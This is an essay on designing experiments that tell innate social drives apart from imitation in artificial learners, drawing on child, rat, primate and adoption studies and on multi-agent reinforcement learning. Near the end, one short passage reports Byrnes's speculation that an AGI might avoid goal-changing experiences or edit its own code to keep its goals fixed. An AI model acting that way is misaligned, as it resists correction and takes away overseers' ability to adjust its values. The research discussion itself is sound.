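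Watching a model may influence children less than taking part. Rosenhan and White (1966), in *Elicitation of Charitable Behavior in Children*, had 120 fourth and fifth graders play a bowling game for gift certificates alongside an adult who gave certificates to charity. When the children later played alone, 48% of them gave, compared with none of ten children who had seen no model. But nearly 90% of those who gave alone had already given in the adult's presence, so they had practiced as well as watched. White (1967), in *The Elicitation and Durability of Altruistic Behavior in Children*, tested watching and practicing separately and found that when the stakes were reasonably high, watching alone was not enough to make children give.

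The learner should therefore have its own food and hungry partner, and be able to act while the recording plays. It should also pass the copying check with recordings, because a learner that copies live experts may ignore recorded ones that never respond to it. If learners keep sharing after selfish recordings but stop among live selfish experts, they stopped because of something the live experts did to them, such as taking their food.

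### Admired and disliked experts

People copy selectively, as Byrnes's skateboarding example illustrated, and may even do the opposite of what they see. Byrnes notes that thirteen-year-olds sometimes make a show of breaking the norms of forty-year-olds. This complicates the whole test, because a learner that shares among selfish experts may dislike them rather than care whether its partner eats.

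Some children do react against a model. Eisenberg and Geisheker (1979), in *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*, varied how competent a generous model appeared to 77 third graders. Competent models made the children more generous, but children who saw an incompetent generous model gave significantly less than the control group. A selfish expert who seems incompetent might similarly make a learner more generous, which is one more reason to match the experts' skill.

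To test whether an expert's standing matters, the experimenter varies standing and generosity independently. Each learner watches experts that are admired and generous, admired and selfish, disliked and generous, or disliked and selfish. The table gives the expected change in generosity relative to learners that watched neutral experts. These predictions assume the free choice described above, since learners that never share at baseline cannot share less.

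| What produces the generosity | Admired, generous | Admired, selfish | Disliked, generous | Disliked, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive that responds to hunger | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Plain copying | More | Less | More | Less |
| Copying for approval | More | Less | No change or less | No change or more |

The admired selfish expert is the most demanding test of a drive that responds to hunger, because neither imitation nor dislike can explain why a learner shares in its company. Sharing only around disliked selfish experts is much weaker evidence of such a drive. Learners may also have several motives. If sharing falls a little among admired selfish experts but stays well above the level of drive-off learners, the most likely explanation is that the learners have a drive that responds to hunger but also copy the experts to some extent.

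This comparison should also include learners with the social drive turned off. Such a learner may still prefer to copy experts whose routes have led it to food. It would then follow the "admired" experts and ignore the others without seeking anyone's approval.

The way to make a learner admire an expert depends on the learner's design. Byrnes suggests that the human brain tracks whether another person is a friend or an enemy and, separately, how much the encounter matters. If the learner's specification includes such variables, the experimenter can set them directly. Otherwise the learner needs a history with each expert. That history must not involve food, because an expert that feeds the learner or steals from it is also demonstrating generosity or selfishness. It would be safer for the expert to open doors for the learner or stand in its way. A further group, whose experts have no history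 with the learner, helps to distinguish disliking an expert from finding it unimportant.

Researchers need to check that the learner regards the experts differently, for example by letting an admired expert and a disliked one use different food boxes and seeing which box the learner opens. Without this check, a null result is hard to interpret, as in Rosenhan and White's experiment. Before the bowling game, some children had a pleasant encounter with the adult, some an unpleasant one and some none, and the kind of encounter had no effect on later giving. Children may copy generosity from people they dislike, or one bad encounter may not have made them dislike the adult, in which case the result provides little evidence about the effect of standing.

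### Agents that match one another's niceness

Some social drives should fail this test when they work correctly. For example, a drive to treat others as they treat you will produce selfish behavior when others are selfish.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built agents with such a drive. Their "innovators" learned from their own rewards alone. Their "imitators" earned an additional reward for matching an innovator's conduct:

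r = −(N(imitator) − N(innovator))²

N is a score for how nice an agent's recent actions have been, with older actions counting for less. In a game called *Coins*, two players each gain a point for any coin they pick up, but if a player takes a coin of the other player's color, the other player loses two points. One version of N subtracts a point for each such coin taken. The imitator's additional reward falls by the same amount whether it is nicer or nastier than the innovator by a given margin. If the innovator's score is −3 and the imitator's is 0, the imitator's additional reward is −9, and it can improve this by taking the innovator's coins until its own score is also −3.

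Eccles and colleagues found that a selfish agent cooperated when other agents imitated it. In *Cleanup*, five agents collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing. A group of one selfish innovator and four imitators collected far more apples than a group of five selfish agents. The innovator led periodic trips to the river and the imitators joined in, so everyone had apples.

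The innovator had no social drive, though someone watching it might well credit it with one. It cleaned because its imitating companions would stop cleaning if it stopped. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of the trained innovator together without imitators and let them go on learning, cleaning and total rewards quickly fell. In the terms of the earlier grid, ordinary incentives produced the innovator's behavior, and changing its companions revealed this.

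Copying actions was not enough to produce this cooperation. Eccles and colleagues trained imitators to act like the innovator without rewarding them for matching its niceness, and the group did no better than selfish agents. These imitators pick up the innovator's general habits over many episodes, but they don't respond within an episode to what the innovator has just done, so the innovator never learns that selfishness lowers its own reward.

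A drive to match others is easy to mistake for copying to win approval. Learners with either drive share after watching generous experts and hoard after watching selfish ones, while drive-off learners hoard in both cases. Varying how much learners admire the expert can separate the two drives. Eccles and colleagues' formula has no term for admiration, so a learner with the matching drive would match a disliked expert as closely as an admired one.

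Recordings of an expert can show what the learner is matching. In a second version of the imitator, a network learned to estimate niceness from how the innovator's actions affected the imitator's own future rewards. Its estimates were sensible in *Coins*, averaging −0.35 for picking up the wrong coin and almost zero for everything else. A recorded expert can't affect the learner's rewards, so this network should come to rate everything in a recording as neutral, leaving the learner nothing to match. An imitator whose N counts visible acts, such as cleaning the river, would respond to a recording as it does to a live expert.

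A learner that hoards among live selfish experts but shares after watching recorded ones may be reciprocating, or it may just be hungry. To find out which, the experimenter can put the learner back with the live experts and give it extra food at random times until it eats as much as learners in the generous group. If hunger was the cause, sharing should recover. A reciprocating learner will keep hoarding, because the experts' behavior still affects how much food it gets.

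## Cross-fostering learners between demonstrator populations

Experiments with selfish experts test whether a drive withstands a bad example, but not whether two different drives would lead to different behavior, or whether that difference would remain if each learner grew up among agents of the other type. In many animals, the parents supply both the genes and the early company, so an observer can't tell which made the offspring behave like its parents. Biologists separate the two by cross-fostering the young with adults of another type, and the same method works with artificial learners.

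### Two drives and two populations

Suppose one specification rewards "hunger learners" when a hungry partner eats, and another penalizes "equality learners" for any difference between their food and their partner's. Each type has a matching population of experts. Hunger experts feed hungry neighbors and otherwise keep what they find. Equality experts split every find in half, even with a neighbor that has just eaten.

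The experiment measures whether learners split food with a well-fed partner, which the equality drive rewards but the hunger drive doesn't. The experimenter randomly assigns half of the hunger learners and half of the equality learners to each demonstrator population, and later tests all of them with the same kind of unfamiliar partner. The table shows which learners would split food with a well-fed partner under four simple explanations.

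| What splitting depends on | Hunger learner, hunger population | Hunger learner, equality population | Equality learner, hunger population | Equality learner, equality population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's type | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The foster group | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both together | No | No | No | Yes |
| Either one | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If splitting follows the learner's type, the drives explain the difference, since learners of both types had the same companions. If it follows the foster group, the difference between the drives doesn't matter for this behavior. Something the drives share may still matter, such as making both types of learner attend to what others eat. Raising drive-off learners in the same two populations would test for that.

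When a behavior needs both an innate drive and the right experience, an experimenter can easily misread its absence. An experimenter who raised equality learners only in the hunger population would see no splitting and might rule out the equality drive, when the learners had only lacked the right experience.

A learner that behaves like its foster group isn't necessarily imitating it. In the equality population, a learner receives half of whatever its neighbors find, and it may split its own food because its neighbors stop giving to anyone who doesn't. Replacing the live experts with recordings, as in the tests with selfish experts, removes this incentive.

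Each population should also have an arbitrary custom, to show whether learners copy the residents at all. De Waal and Bonnie (2009) describe in *In Tune with Others* how their team started such customs in two groups of chimpanzees. They trained one high-ranking female in each group to drop plastic tokens into a container for food. One female used a bucket and the other a chute, for the same reward. A different custom then spread in each group. If a hunger learner adopts the equality population's container but still keeps its food from well-fed partners, it has copied the residents' custom but not their food splitting.

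### Moving a learner without changing its kind of company

If some learners move to a new population while others stay, the move itself could change the behavior of those that move. They lose familiar companions, may not understand the new population's signals, and may copy less. De Waal and Bonnie's capuchin monkeys watched another monkey open one of three boxes and then chose a box themselves. When only the demonstrator found food, they matched the choices of monkeys they were close to in 59% of trials and those of monkeys they had more conflict with in 45%, compared with 33% expected by chance. The difference appeared under only one of three reward arrangements, in ten monkeys, but it makes it plausible that a newcomer without friends would be slower to pick up local habits.

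*Sham fostering* measures the effect of the move itself. The experimenter moves some hunger learners to a second hunger population at the same point in training as others move to the equality population, and does the same with equality learners. The second hunger population should have its own arbitrary custom, or sham-fostered learners will have less to relearn than cross-fostered ones. Comparing sham-fostered learners with those that stayed shows the effect of moving, and comparing them with cross-fostered learners shows the effect of being among the other type. If every learner instead enters its population at the first step of training, there is no move to control for, so the right comparison is with learners raised among their own type.

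In a simulation, unlike with animals, the experimenter can stop the residents from learning, so that a newcomer can't gradually change its foster group, and can give each learner its own copy of the population, so that learners don't influence one another. But testing 50 learners in 50 copies of one equality population shows only how learners respond to that population, which may have quirks unrelated to equality. A claim about equality populations in general requires several populations of each kind, each trained from a fresh random start.

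### Rats raised by another strain

The best-known cross-fostering experiment on helping used rats. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues put a free rat in an arena with another rat shut inside a clear plastic restrainer. The restrainer's door was designed to open only from outside. If the free rat hadn't opened it after 40 minutes, an experimenter opened it halfway. The test ran daily for 12 days, or 13 for fostered rats. A rat counted as an opener if it opened the door on two consecutive days and at least three times in all.

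Every free rat was a male of the white Sprague-Dawley strain. The trapped rat was either another Sprague-Dawley or a Long-Evans, which is black and white.

| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with own strain | Own-strain cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with own strain | Own-strain stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with own strain | Long-Evans stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Lived with a Long-Evans rat | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
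| Lived with a Long-Evans rat for two weeks, then with own strain | Long-Evans stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Fostered in a Long-Evans litter | Own-strain stranger | 1 of 8 |
| Fostered in a Long-Evans litter | Long-Evans stranger | 5 of 8 |

Sprague-Dawley rats freed trapped strangers of their own strain but seldom freed Long-Evans strangers. Two weeks with a single Long-Evans rat were enough to make most rats free Long-Evans strangers too. To test whether the preference for their own strain was innate or also came from experience, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues moved newborn Sprague-Dawley pups into Long-Evans litters. They put two in each litter and removed one after about six days. After their eleventh day, almost none of the fostered rats met another Sprague-Dawley until the test at two months. As adults, they freed Long-Evans strangers but mostly left Sprague-Dawley strangers trapped.

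The evidence for a difference between the two fostered groups, with 1 opener among 8 rats against 5 among 8, is statistically weak. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues report a chi-square p-value of 0.04, but that test is unreliable with so few animals. Fisher's exact test gives about 0.12.

A second comparison has a much smaller p-value, about 0.005 by Fisher's test, but a flawed design. Only 1 of 8 fostered rats freed own-strain strangers, against 10 of 12 ordinary rats, but the ordinary rats had not been fostered at all. Fostered rats were more anxious, spending 33 seconds of each minute in the corners of an empty arena compared with 25 for other rats. Those that became openers also began later, on about day 8 instead of day 4 or 5, so more of them might have opened the door in a longer test. The experiment lacked a control group of Sprague-Dawley pups fostered by other Sprague-Dawley mothers,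 which Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues acknowledge they needed to explain the anxiety. If such pups had grown up to free strangers as often as ordinary rats do, fostering itself could not explain why only one of the eight fostered rats did so.

Anxiety is a poor explanation for the difference between the two fostered groups, because both went through the same procedure. The conditions without fostering also point to familiarity. In those conditions, 34 of 47 rats freed a rat of a familiar strain (summed from the table; the article's printed total is 33), compared with 5 of 24 for an unfamiliar one. The only fostered rat to free a rat of its own strain was the one that had been with another Sprague-Dawley pup after its eyes opened, which is consistent with familiarity but is only one animal. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that experience determines which strain a rat will help, though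 the fostering result needs repeating with more rats and the missing control. It also needs a group of Long-Evans pups raised by Sprague-Dawleys, since fostering in only one direction filled just half of the two-by-two design.

The foster families never demonstrated how to release a trapped rat. Some free rats may have seen the door move, because about 30% of trapped rats pushed it open from inside before the experimenters blocked it. The rats learned whom to help, which is different from learning to help by imitation. They could have an innate motive to relieve distress that responds only to familiar kinds of rat, or they could be willing to help any rat but too wary of an unfamiliar strain. The second explanation fits the finding that rats that did not open the door spent less time near the restrainer and fought more with the other rat after its release.

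An artificial learner could behave the same way if its decoder had learned to recognize hunger only in agents that looked like its foster group. A hunger learner could then ignore a partner of an unfamiliar color and seem to have lost its drive. To avoid this confusion, the two populations should look alike, or every learner should meet test partners of both appearances.

### Quarrelsome monkeys among peaceful ones

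An earlier experiment with monkeys included the kind of control missing from the rat work. After a fight, stumptail macaques usually approach their opponent in a friendly way, but rhesus macaques seldom do. In *Modification of Reconciliation Behavior Through Social Experience*, de Waal and Johanowicz (1993) housed juveniles of both species together for five months. Control rhesus monkeys of the same ages and sexes went through the same procedure without meeting stumptails, so the move and the handling can't explain a difference between the groups. The rhesus monkeys housed with stumptails tripled the proportion of their fights that they reconciled. Their grooming and aggression both fell over time, so they had not become friendlier in every way.

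Researchers have to separate reconciliation from contact that would have happened anyway. de Waal (2000), in *Primates*, describes the standard method. An observer follows one of the opponents for perhaps ten minutes after a fight, and again for the same time when there has been no fight. A pair counts as "attracted" if it makes friendly contact sooner after the fight and as "dispersed" if it does so sooner in the control period. The conciliatory tendency is

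CT = (attracted pairs − dispersed pairs) / all pairs

If 18 of 40 pairs are attracted and 6 dispersed, CT is (18 − 6)/40, or 30%. The same correction would work for a learner that hands out food all the time, because subtracting what it gives to well-fed partners from what it gives to hungry ones shows how much it responds to hunger.

The rhesus monkeys gradually became more conciliatory while they lived with stumptails, and the change persisted after the stumptails left. During six weeks with only their own species, their conciliatory tendency was three to four times that of rhesus monkeys that had never met stumptails. But their companions in those weeks had also lived with stumptails, so each monkey may have kept making peace partly because the others did. Six weeks among ordinary rhesus monkeys would have been a harder test of whether the change lasted.

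Although de Waal calls the stumptails the "tutor" species, the rhesus monkeys may not have imitated them. In *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source* (de Waal, 2004), he mentions that the stumptails dominated the mixed groups, so physical aggression was rare. A young rhesus monkey that approached a recent opponent was therefore less likely to be bitten, and may have learned from its own experience that approaching works. De Waal and Johanowicz suggest that contact with a more relaxed species changed the monkeys' "social attitude", which need not involve copying any particular act.

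Experimenters can separate these explanations by looking at the form of the behavior. Stumptails reconcile by holding each other's hips. An experimenter with artificial learners could give the foster population an equally odd way of making peace, such as circling twice before approaching. Learners that copied their companions should circle too, while learners that discovered on their own that peacemaking is beneficial should have no reason to.

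A similar exchange occurred naturally among wild baboons. De Waal recounts how the most aggressive males in a troop studied by Robert Sapolsky and Lisa Share died, leaving it unusually peaceful. Male baboons leave home after puberty, so within a decade newcomers had replaced all the males, yet the troop stayed peaceful. Sapolsky and Share suspect that the resident females rewarded gentle behavior. If so, the newcomers adopted the local norm because of how the females treated them, whether or not they copied anyone. Because nobody assigned the males to troops, calmer males might also have been more likely to join this one or stay.

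### Convictions in adopted children

Adoption studies apply the two-by-two design to people. In the best-known study, published in 1984, Sarnoff Mednick, William Gabrielli and Barry Hutchings compared the court convictions of sons adopted in Denmark between 1924 and 1947 with those of their biological and adoptive parents.

| | Biological parents convicted | Biological parents not convicted |
|---|---|---|
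| Adoptive parents convicted | 24.5% | 14.7% |
| Adoptive parents not convicted | 20.0% | 13.5% |

A conviction among the biological parents is associated with a conviction rate 6.5 to 10 percentage points higher in the sons, compared with 1 to 4.5 points for a conviction among the adoptive parents. If we treat adoption as a cross-fostering experiment, the sons' behavior mostly follows their biological parents. The 24.5% rate among sons with convictions in both sets of parents comes from only 143 sons and could easily differ by chance from the 20.0% rate among those with convictions only in the biological parents, so it is weak evidence that the two factors strengthen each other.

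The National Research Council's *Danish Adoption Studies* (1994), a review of this research, notes that the link with biological parents held for property crime but not for violence. An earlier analysis of adoptees from Copenhagen had also found that the home had a substantial influence. In that analysis, 27.1% of adopted sons had a criminal record if their adoptive father did, compared with 14.5% if he didn't. This did not replicate in the national sample, and nobody explained why. One analysis counted criminal registrations and the other counted court convictions.

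The Copenhagen figures also show why sham fostering matters. Among adopted men, 16.2% had a criminal record, compared with 8.9% of matched men raised by their own parents. Inheritance could explain the difference, because the adoptees' biological fathers had more convictions, but the National Research Council notes that adoption itself may have raised the rate. Even among adoptees whose biological fathers had no record, 13.6% had a criminal record. There is no true sham group of men adopted at random from one ordinary family into another.

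Another problem, *selective placement*, can make a behavior seem inherited when it isn't. Suppose that sons who grow up in poor districts have a conviction rate of 20% and other sons 10%, whoever their biological parents are. If an agency sends 70% of the sons of convicted parents to poor districts, but only 30% of other sons, their conviction rates will be 17% and 13%. The four-point difference looks like an effect of the biological parents, although only the districts matter. With random assignment, half of each group would go to poor districts and both rates would be 15%. Selective placement is a concern in the Danish data, where the social class of both the biological and the adoptive parents predicted sons' convictions.

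An experimenter can assign artificial learners at random, but selection bias may still arise after assignment. If equality learners often starve in the hunger population and the experimenter analyzes only the survivors, the two foster groups are no longer comparable. The analysis should include every assigned learner, even those whose runs failed. Learners should also enter their populations at the same point in training, because late placement and a larger number of earlier placements both predicted convictions among the Danish adoptees.

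A study can miss an effect of upbringing if the homes it compares are too similar. Only about one in twelve of the Danish adoptive families in the table had a convicted parent. A Swedish study found no significant result for criminality as such, and the National Research Council's *Swedish Adoption Study* suggests that adoptive homes may have been chosen so strictly that they overcame any inherited risk. Differences in how the two countries recorded offenses could also explain the result. Demonstrator populations should therefore differ strongly in the norm being tested. If experts in one population split 55% of their finds and experts in the other split 45%, the learners would behave almost alike even if they copied faithfully.

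The figures in Macmillan's textbook table *Percentage of Children Who Later Committed Crimes* look more like those for a behavior that needs both factors. The rate was 2.9% for children with neither a biological nor an environmental risk, 6.7% with only the environmental risk, 12.1% with only the biological risk, and 40.0% with both. If the two risks simply added up, the last figure would be about 16%. But "environment" here included the number of foster placements and the adoptive father's social class. It measured disruption and hardship as much as the example anyone set, so the table provides little evidence about imitation.

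### Agents that learn from two cultural groups

In AI research, the closest work has trained agents on the behavior of different human groups. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023) recruited 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States to play a version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player cooked onion soup in one half of a kitchen while a computer-controlled chef worked in the other half, where the onions were farther from the stove. Players could put an onion on a bridge between the two halves, which helped the other chef but slowed their own cooking. In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14.

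Oliveira and colleagues then used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function that would produce the observed behavior. They trained one reward function on each group's moves and calculated the ratio of its reward for sharing an onion to its reward for cooking one. The ratio was higher for the agent trained on Latino players, and it stayed higher in six new kitchens without further training, including some where sharing took more steps than cooking. The agents had therefore learned a valuation that carried over to new layouts, not just a memorized route.

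This experiment covers only part of the grid needed to study innate drives, because it had two demonstrator populations but only one type of learner. That learner had no social drive in the sense used here, since its whole reward function came from the demonstrations. The method rewards an agent for reproducing its demonstrators' behavior, so we would expect the agent to behave like its foster group. Each group also had only one reward function, so the difference between groups could partly come from the random start of training. Testing the same two functions in seven kitchens doesn't rule this out.

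The experimenter could easily add the missing half by combining the learned reward with a fixed hunger term in some learners and a fixed equality term in others. Each type would then be trained on each group's demonstrations several times. If learners with the hunger term still favored hungry partners whichever group they had learned from, the fixed term would explain that preference.

Giving can also be hard to interpret in such an experiment, because a learner may pass food for private reasons. The method in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* could help if the experimenter applies it separately to learners from each foster population. If hunger learners from both populations value their partners' meals equally, their upbringing probably didn't change how much they value those meals, even if it changed how they deliver the food.

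### Does variation between cultures point to learned norms?

Exchanging learners takes a lot of computing, and Byrnes has proposed a rule of thumb that would avoid it. In a discussion of whether people have an innate drive for status, he said that when a behavior varies between cultures, it is usually a learned norm that innate drives don't directly reward. When behavior varies among people from a similar culture and environment, he said, this is often evidence of an innate drive whose strength differs from person to person. He asks why only some people would adopt a habit if it were simply a good idea. He allows exceptions to both parts of the rule.

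The rats fit the first half of the rule, because whom rats of the same strain freed depended on whom they had lived with, and this difference was learned. The rule excludes only a drive that *directly* rewards the behavior, so the rats could still have an innate motive to help whose targets depend on experience.

But the rule relies on people in different cultures having much the same drives. That is a reasonable starting assumption for humans, but an experimenter can't make it about two artificial populations with different reward functions. A visitor who saw one population split every find and the other feed only the hungry might infer two learned norms, when each population might be following its own drive. Rhesus and stumptail macaques present the opposite risk. Because they differ in both genes and customs, an observer might have attributed the whole difference in peacemaking to genes,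 and only the exchange showed how much of it could change when the monkeys lived with different companions.

The second half of the rule is less safe for artificial learners. Identical code can produce very different individuals, as it did with the artificial fish. *Overcooked* players in the same demographic categories also differed in how much they shared. Gender, age, ethnic group and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Some of the remaining variation may reflect innate differences in generosity, but skill at the game could matter too. Experience also affected sharing. After one 60-second round in which the computer-controlled chef helped them, players became markedly more generous in the next.

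Byrnes's rule is most useful for choosing what to measure before an experiment. If a behavior differs widely among populations that share a drive, copying is the first explanation to test, and cross-fostering between those populations will show whether newcomers acquire the local version. If the behavior differs only between populations with different drives, the exchange has to include learners with each drive, because the drives and customs have so far always occurred together.

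## Testing which prosocial behaviors survive

By the end of rearing, the experimenter has learners with and without the drive, raised without examples, among generous or selfish experts, or in a foster population. Their behavior still depends partly on who is around them, so the test phase gives all of them the same surroundings. Any systematic difference that remains must come from their drives or their past.

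### Running and scoring the test

The experimenter first removes every demonstrator, live or recorded, and any peers from the learner's past. Each learner then meets the same scripted partners in the same series of situations, starting with the same food and energy. An experimenter can save a copy of an artificial learner at the end of rearing and start every situation from that copy, so the order of the situations doesn't affect the results. An animal, by contrast, carries its experience of one trial into the next.

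| What to score | Measure in the food-passing world |
|---|---|
| The act | How often the learner passes food to a hungry partner, minus how often it passes food to a well-fed one |
| The recipient | The same figure for each kind of partner |
| The form | Which hatch or route the learner uses |
| The cost accepted | The greatest distance from which it still delivers food at least half the time |

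The experimenter compares these scores with those of two groups: a reference group that has the drive and grew up among generous experts, and a baseline group that has no drive and grew up without examples. A behavior is *intact* if it matches the reference group on all four scores, and *changed* if the learner performs the act as often as the reference group but in another form or toward other recipients. It is *lost* if it is no more common than in the baseline group, and *reversed* if the learner does the opposite more often than the baseline group does, for example by knocking food out of a hungry partner's reach. Anything in between is a partial loss, best reported as a number.

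Suppose the reference group feeds a hungry partner 80% of the time and always uses the left hatch, as its experts did. Learners with the drive but no demonstrators feed the partner 78% of the time but use both hatches equally. The act survives in a different form, so the drive was enough to produce giving, and the experts supplied only the choice of hatch. The target of the act can also change, as it did for the rats raised in another strain's litters, which freed the foster strain more readily than their own.

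A total score would hide such differences, as the Melting Pot contest illustrates. The contest's 23 teams entered agents in a collection of simulated worlds that test how agents deal with unfamiliar others. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates seven abilities for each entry from its scores in 51 scenarios, including reciprocity, forgiveness and prosocial treatment of newcomers. The organizers had marked which abilities each scenario demanded. The paper's model calculates an entry's expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by multiplying seven factors, one for each ability. If the scenario demands an ability, the factor is the entry's level of that ability. If it doesn't, the factor is a "base chance" that reflects how well the entry does without the demand. An entry with a base chance of 0.9 and a reciprocity of 0.5 should score 0.9⁷, or 0.48, in a scenario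 that demands none of the abilities, and 0.9⁶ × 0.5, or 0.27, in one that demands only reciprocity.

The entries with the highest total scores tended to have a high base chance of success, so they did especially well in scenarios that demanded no prosocial ability. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, following conventions and treating newcomers well. The winning entry used a strategy written by hand for particular worlds.

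These profiles are more informative than a ranking, but Tešić and colleagues inferred them from the agents' rewards without counting prosocial acts, so an entry could rate as reciprocal without returning a favor. Three of the organizers' original demands (time pressure, ostracism and choice of partner) also occurred in exactly the same scenarios, so no analysis of the scores could have distinguished them. A sharing experiment should count prosocial acts and include situations that call for each behavior without the others.

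### Freezing the learner or letting it learn

The experimenter can *freeze* the learner's network before the test, so that it no longer changes, or let the learner keep learning. A frozen test shows what the learner acquired during rearing. Continued learning shows which behaviors its reward function sustains, because the consequences of each act can strengthen or weaken the habit. Running both tests on copies of the same learner is useful. If a frozen copy shares and a copy that keeps learning soon stops, the learner had acquired a habit that its rewards do not support. If only the second copy shares, it learned to share during the test.

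In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes learning a fact, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, from acquiring a desire, as when someone tries a new activity and enjoys it. This distinction suggests a third kind of test. If a learner keeps its model of the world separate from its estimates of what is good, the experimenter can freeze the estimates and let the model keep learning. The learner can then find its way around an unfamiliar test room with the motives it had at the end of rearing, whereas a fully frozen learner might fail to deliver food there only because it is lost. The test can't be used on the many simple learners that have one network for both functions.

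Which result matters more depends on how the designer intends to use the agent. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a dilemma about whether an AGI's sense of what is good should keep updating. If it does, new technologies will eventually put the AGI in situations where the reward signal no longer matches what its designers meant. If it stops, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until its old values no longer mean what they did. He leans toward continued updating, which is how people work. An agent that will keep learning in use needs to pass the test with continued learning, even if it does well when frozen.

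### Why the influence of childhood might fade

Byrnes expects an agent's upbringing to matter less and less if the agent never stops learning. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he favors the view that people keep settling into whatever best satisfies their innate reward function in their current company, whether that is their parents, their friends or adult society, over the view that children learn habits and then keep them for life. According to *Social drives 1*, desires last only if they capture a persistent pattern in the reward function; otherwise, the brain unlearns them when the reward they predict does not come.

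A simple learning rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a learner expects an act to bring a reward of V. After each try, it moves V a fraction α of the way toward r, the reward it actually received:

V ← V + α(r − V)

If rearing left the learner with V = 1 and the act is no longer rewarded, V after n tries is (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, V falls to 0.35 after 10 tries and below 0.1 after 22. Under this rule, the learner unlearns the act only by performing it, so the experimenter should track how sharing declines with the number of opportunities to share as well as with time.

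Byrnes uses the same reasoning against Beren Millidge, who argued in 2023 that empathy arises by default in brains that learn to predict reward. Byrnes grants that seeing someone else eat chocolate might at first make an observer expect a reward, because watching and eating have a lot in common. But the observer gets no chocolate, so the prediction fails each time and the brain learns to tell the two situations apart. *Against empathy-by-default* gives his full argument. An experimenter could test this disagreement with drive-off learners. If Millidge is right, they should show some lasting sympathy, but if Byrnes is right, any sympathy should disappear as they keep learning.

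Byrnes's evidence that the effects of childhood fade comes from humans. *Heritability* (2025) reviews twin and adoption studies in which growing up in the same home did little to make adults' personalities more alike. Byrnes also points to rapid cultural changes, such as American acceptance of gay marriage, which would be hard to explain if adults were stuck with what they learned as children. But he emphasizes that the adoption studies mostly compare ordinary middle-class homes, and he thinks extreme neglect may well have lasting effects. A learner raised alone or entirely among selfish experts has a far from ordinary childhood, so these studies are weak evidence about how quickly the effects of that childhood would fade.

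Byrnes gives several exceptions even among people with ordinary childhoods. Regional accents and some phobias last into adulthood, and many people keep the religion or political party they grew up with. Someone who grew up in the tiny town of Churubusco, Indiana, is much more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, because they know the town exists and what living there is like. Byrnes calls this "seeding ideas" and thinks it matters little for obvious options such as dishonesty, which everyone has tried by adulthood. A commenter on the 2023 post went further and suggested that early experience can set people on a course they don't have time to leave in one lifetime, because there are so many possible ways to live.

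Byrnes thinks childhood could matter more for an AGI because it may take irreversible actions before its early influences fade. It could also lock in its early desires. Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't come to want them, and an AGI might likewise avoid experiences that would change its goals. It might also edit its own code to keep those goals from changing.

### Switching the drive off after rearing

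If Byrnes is broadly right, the speed at which a behavior fades is evidence about what was sustaining it. To test this, the experimenter starts with learners that have social drives and that share after growing up among generous experts. The experimenter makes four copies of each learner, and all four go on learning with the same hungry partner. Two copies keep their social drives. In the other two, the experimenter sets the weight of every social drive to zero and leaves the rest of the reward function unchanged. Only one copy in each pair can still watch the experts.

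Except in the last row, the table shows predictions for a learner that loses food by sharing and gets nothing in return. All the predictions depend on the learner copying even customs that leave it worse off, which the copying check should have established.

| What sustains sharing | Drive on, experts stay | Drive on, experts leave | Drive off, experts stay | Drive off, experts leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
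| Drive that responds to hunger | Lasts | Lasts | Fades | Fades |
| Plain copying | Lasts | Fades | Lasts | Fades |
| Copying for approval | Lasts | Fades | Fades | Fades |
| Either the drive or copying | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts | Fades |
| Ordinary incentives | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts |

To compare speeds, the experimenter can calculate a half-life, the number of hungry moments it takes for the learner's sharing rate to fall halfway to the baseline group's. If the learner starts by sharing at 80% of hungry moments and the baseline group shares at 4%, the halfway point is 42%. A half-life of 300 without the drive, and no decline after 5,000 hungry moments without the experts, would indicate that the drive was sustaining the behavior. It also helps to measure how fast the learner drops a copied custom that has no social meaning but sets it back as much as sharing does, such as a long detour.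 The four copies shared one upbringing, so they count as a single training run.

If an experimenter removes only the experts and the learner keeps sharing, the social drive can seem to be the cause when it isn't. The learner may have copied sharing and then kept it because its partner returns favors. To find out whether sharing brings other rewards, the experimenter can directly train a learner with the drive turned off to pass food, then let it learn freely. If it keeps passing food, something other than the drive may be rewarding the act.

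A habit may also last because the learner never tries anything else. A learner that passes food whenever it is hungry may not discover that it would now earn more reward by eating. Byrnes thinks human lives contain a lot of "shaking the jar", such as new jobs and relationships, which leads people to try alternatives. The experimenter can prompt the learners to try alternatives by making all four copies act at random in, say, 5% of moments.

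The opposite mistake is to conclude that a drive has failed because sharing fades while the drive is on. Byrnes points out that if a drive makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, people have a reason to help but also a reason to look away. He thinks people resist looking away partly because they enjoy imagining that others would admire their compassion. A learner without this second drive might stop sharing and face the wall, especially if its first drive depends on what it can see. The experimenter should record how often the learner looks at its partner, and include some situations where it can't look away.

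A behavior can also fade because the system that provides the drive's input changes. Byrnes suggests that the brain has a learned detector for other people that keeps working when no one is present but updates only when someone is, so people do not unlearn compassion in solitude. During a long stretch alone, an artificial learner whose detector kept updating might lose its ability to recognize hunger. Freezing the detector in some copies of the learner would show whether this had happened.

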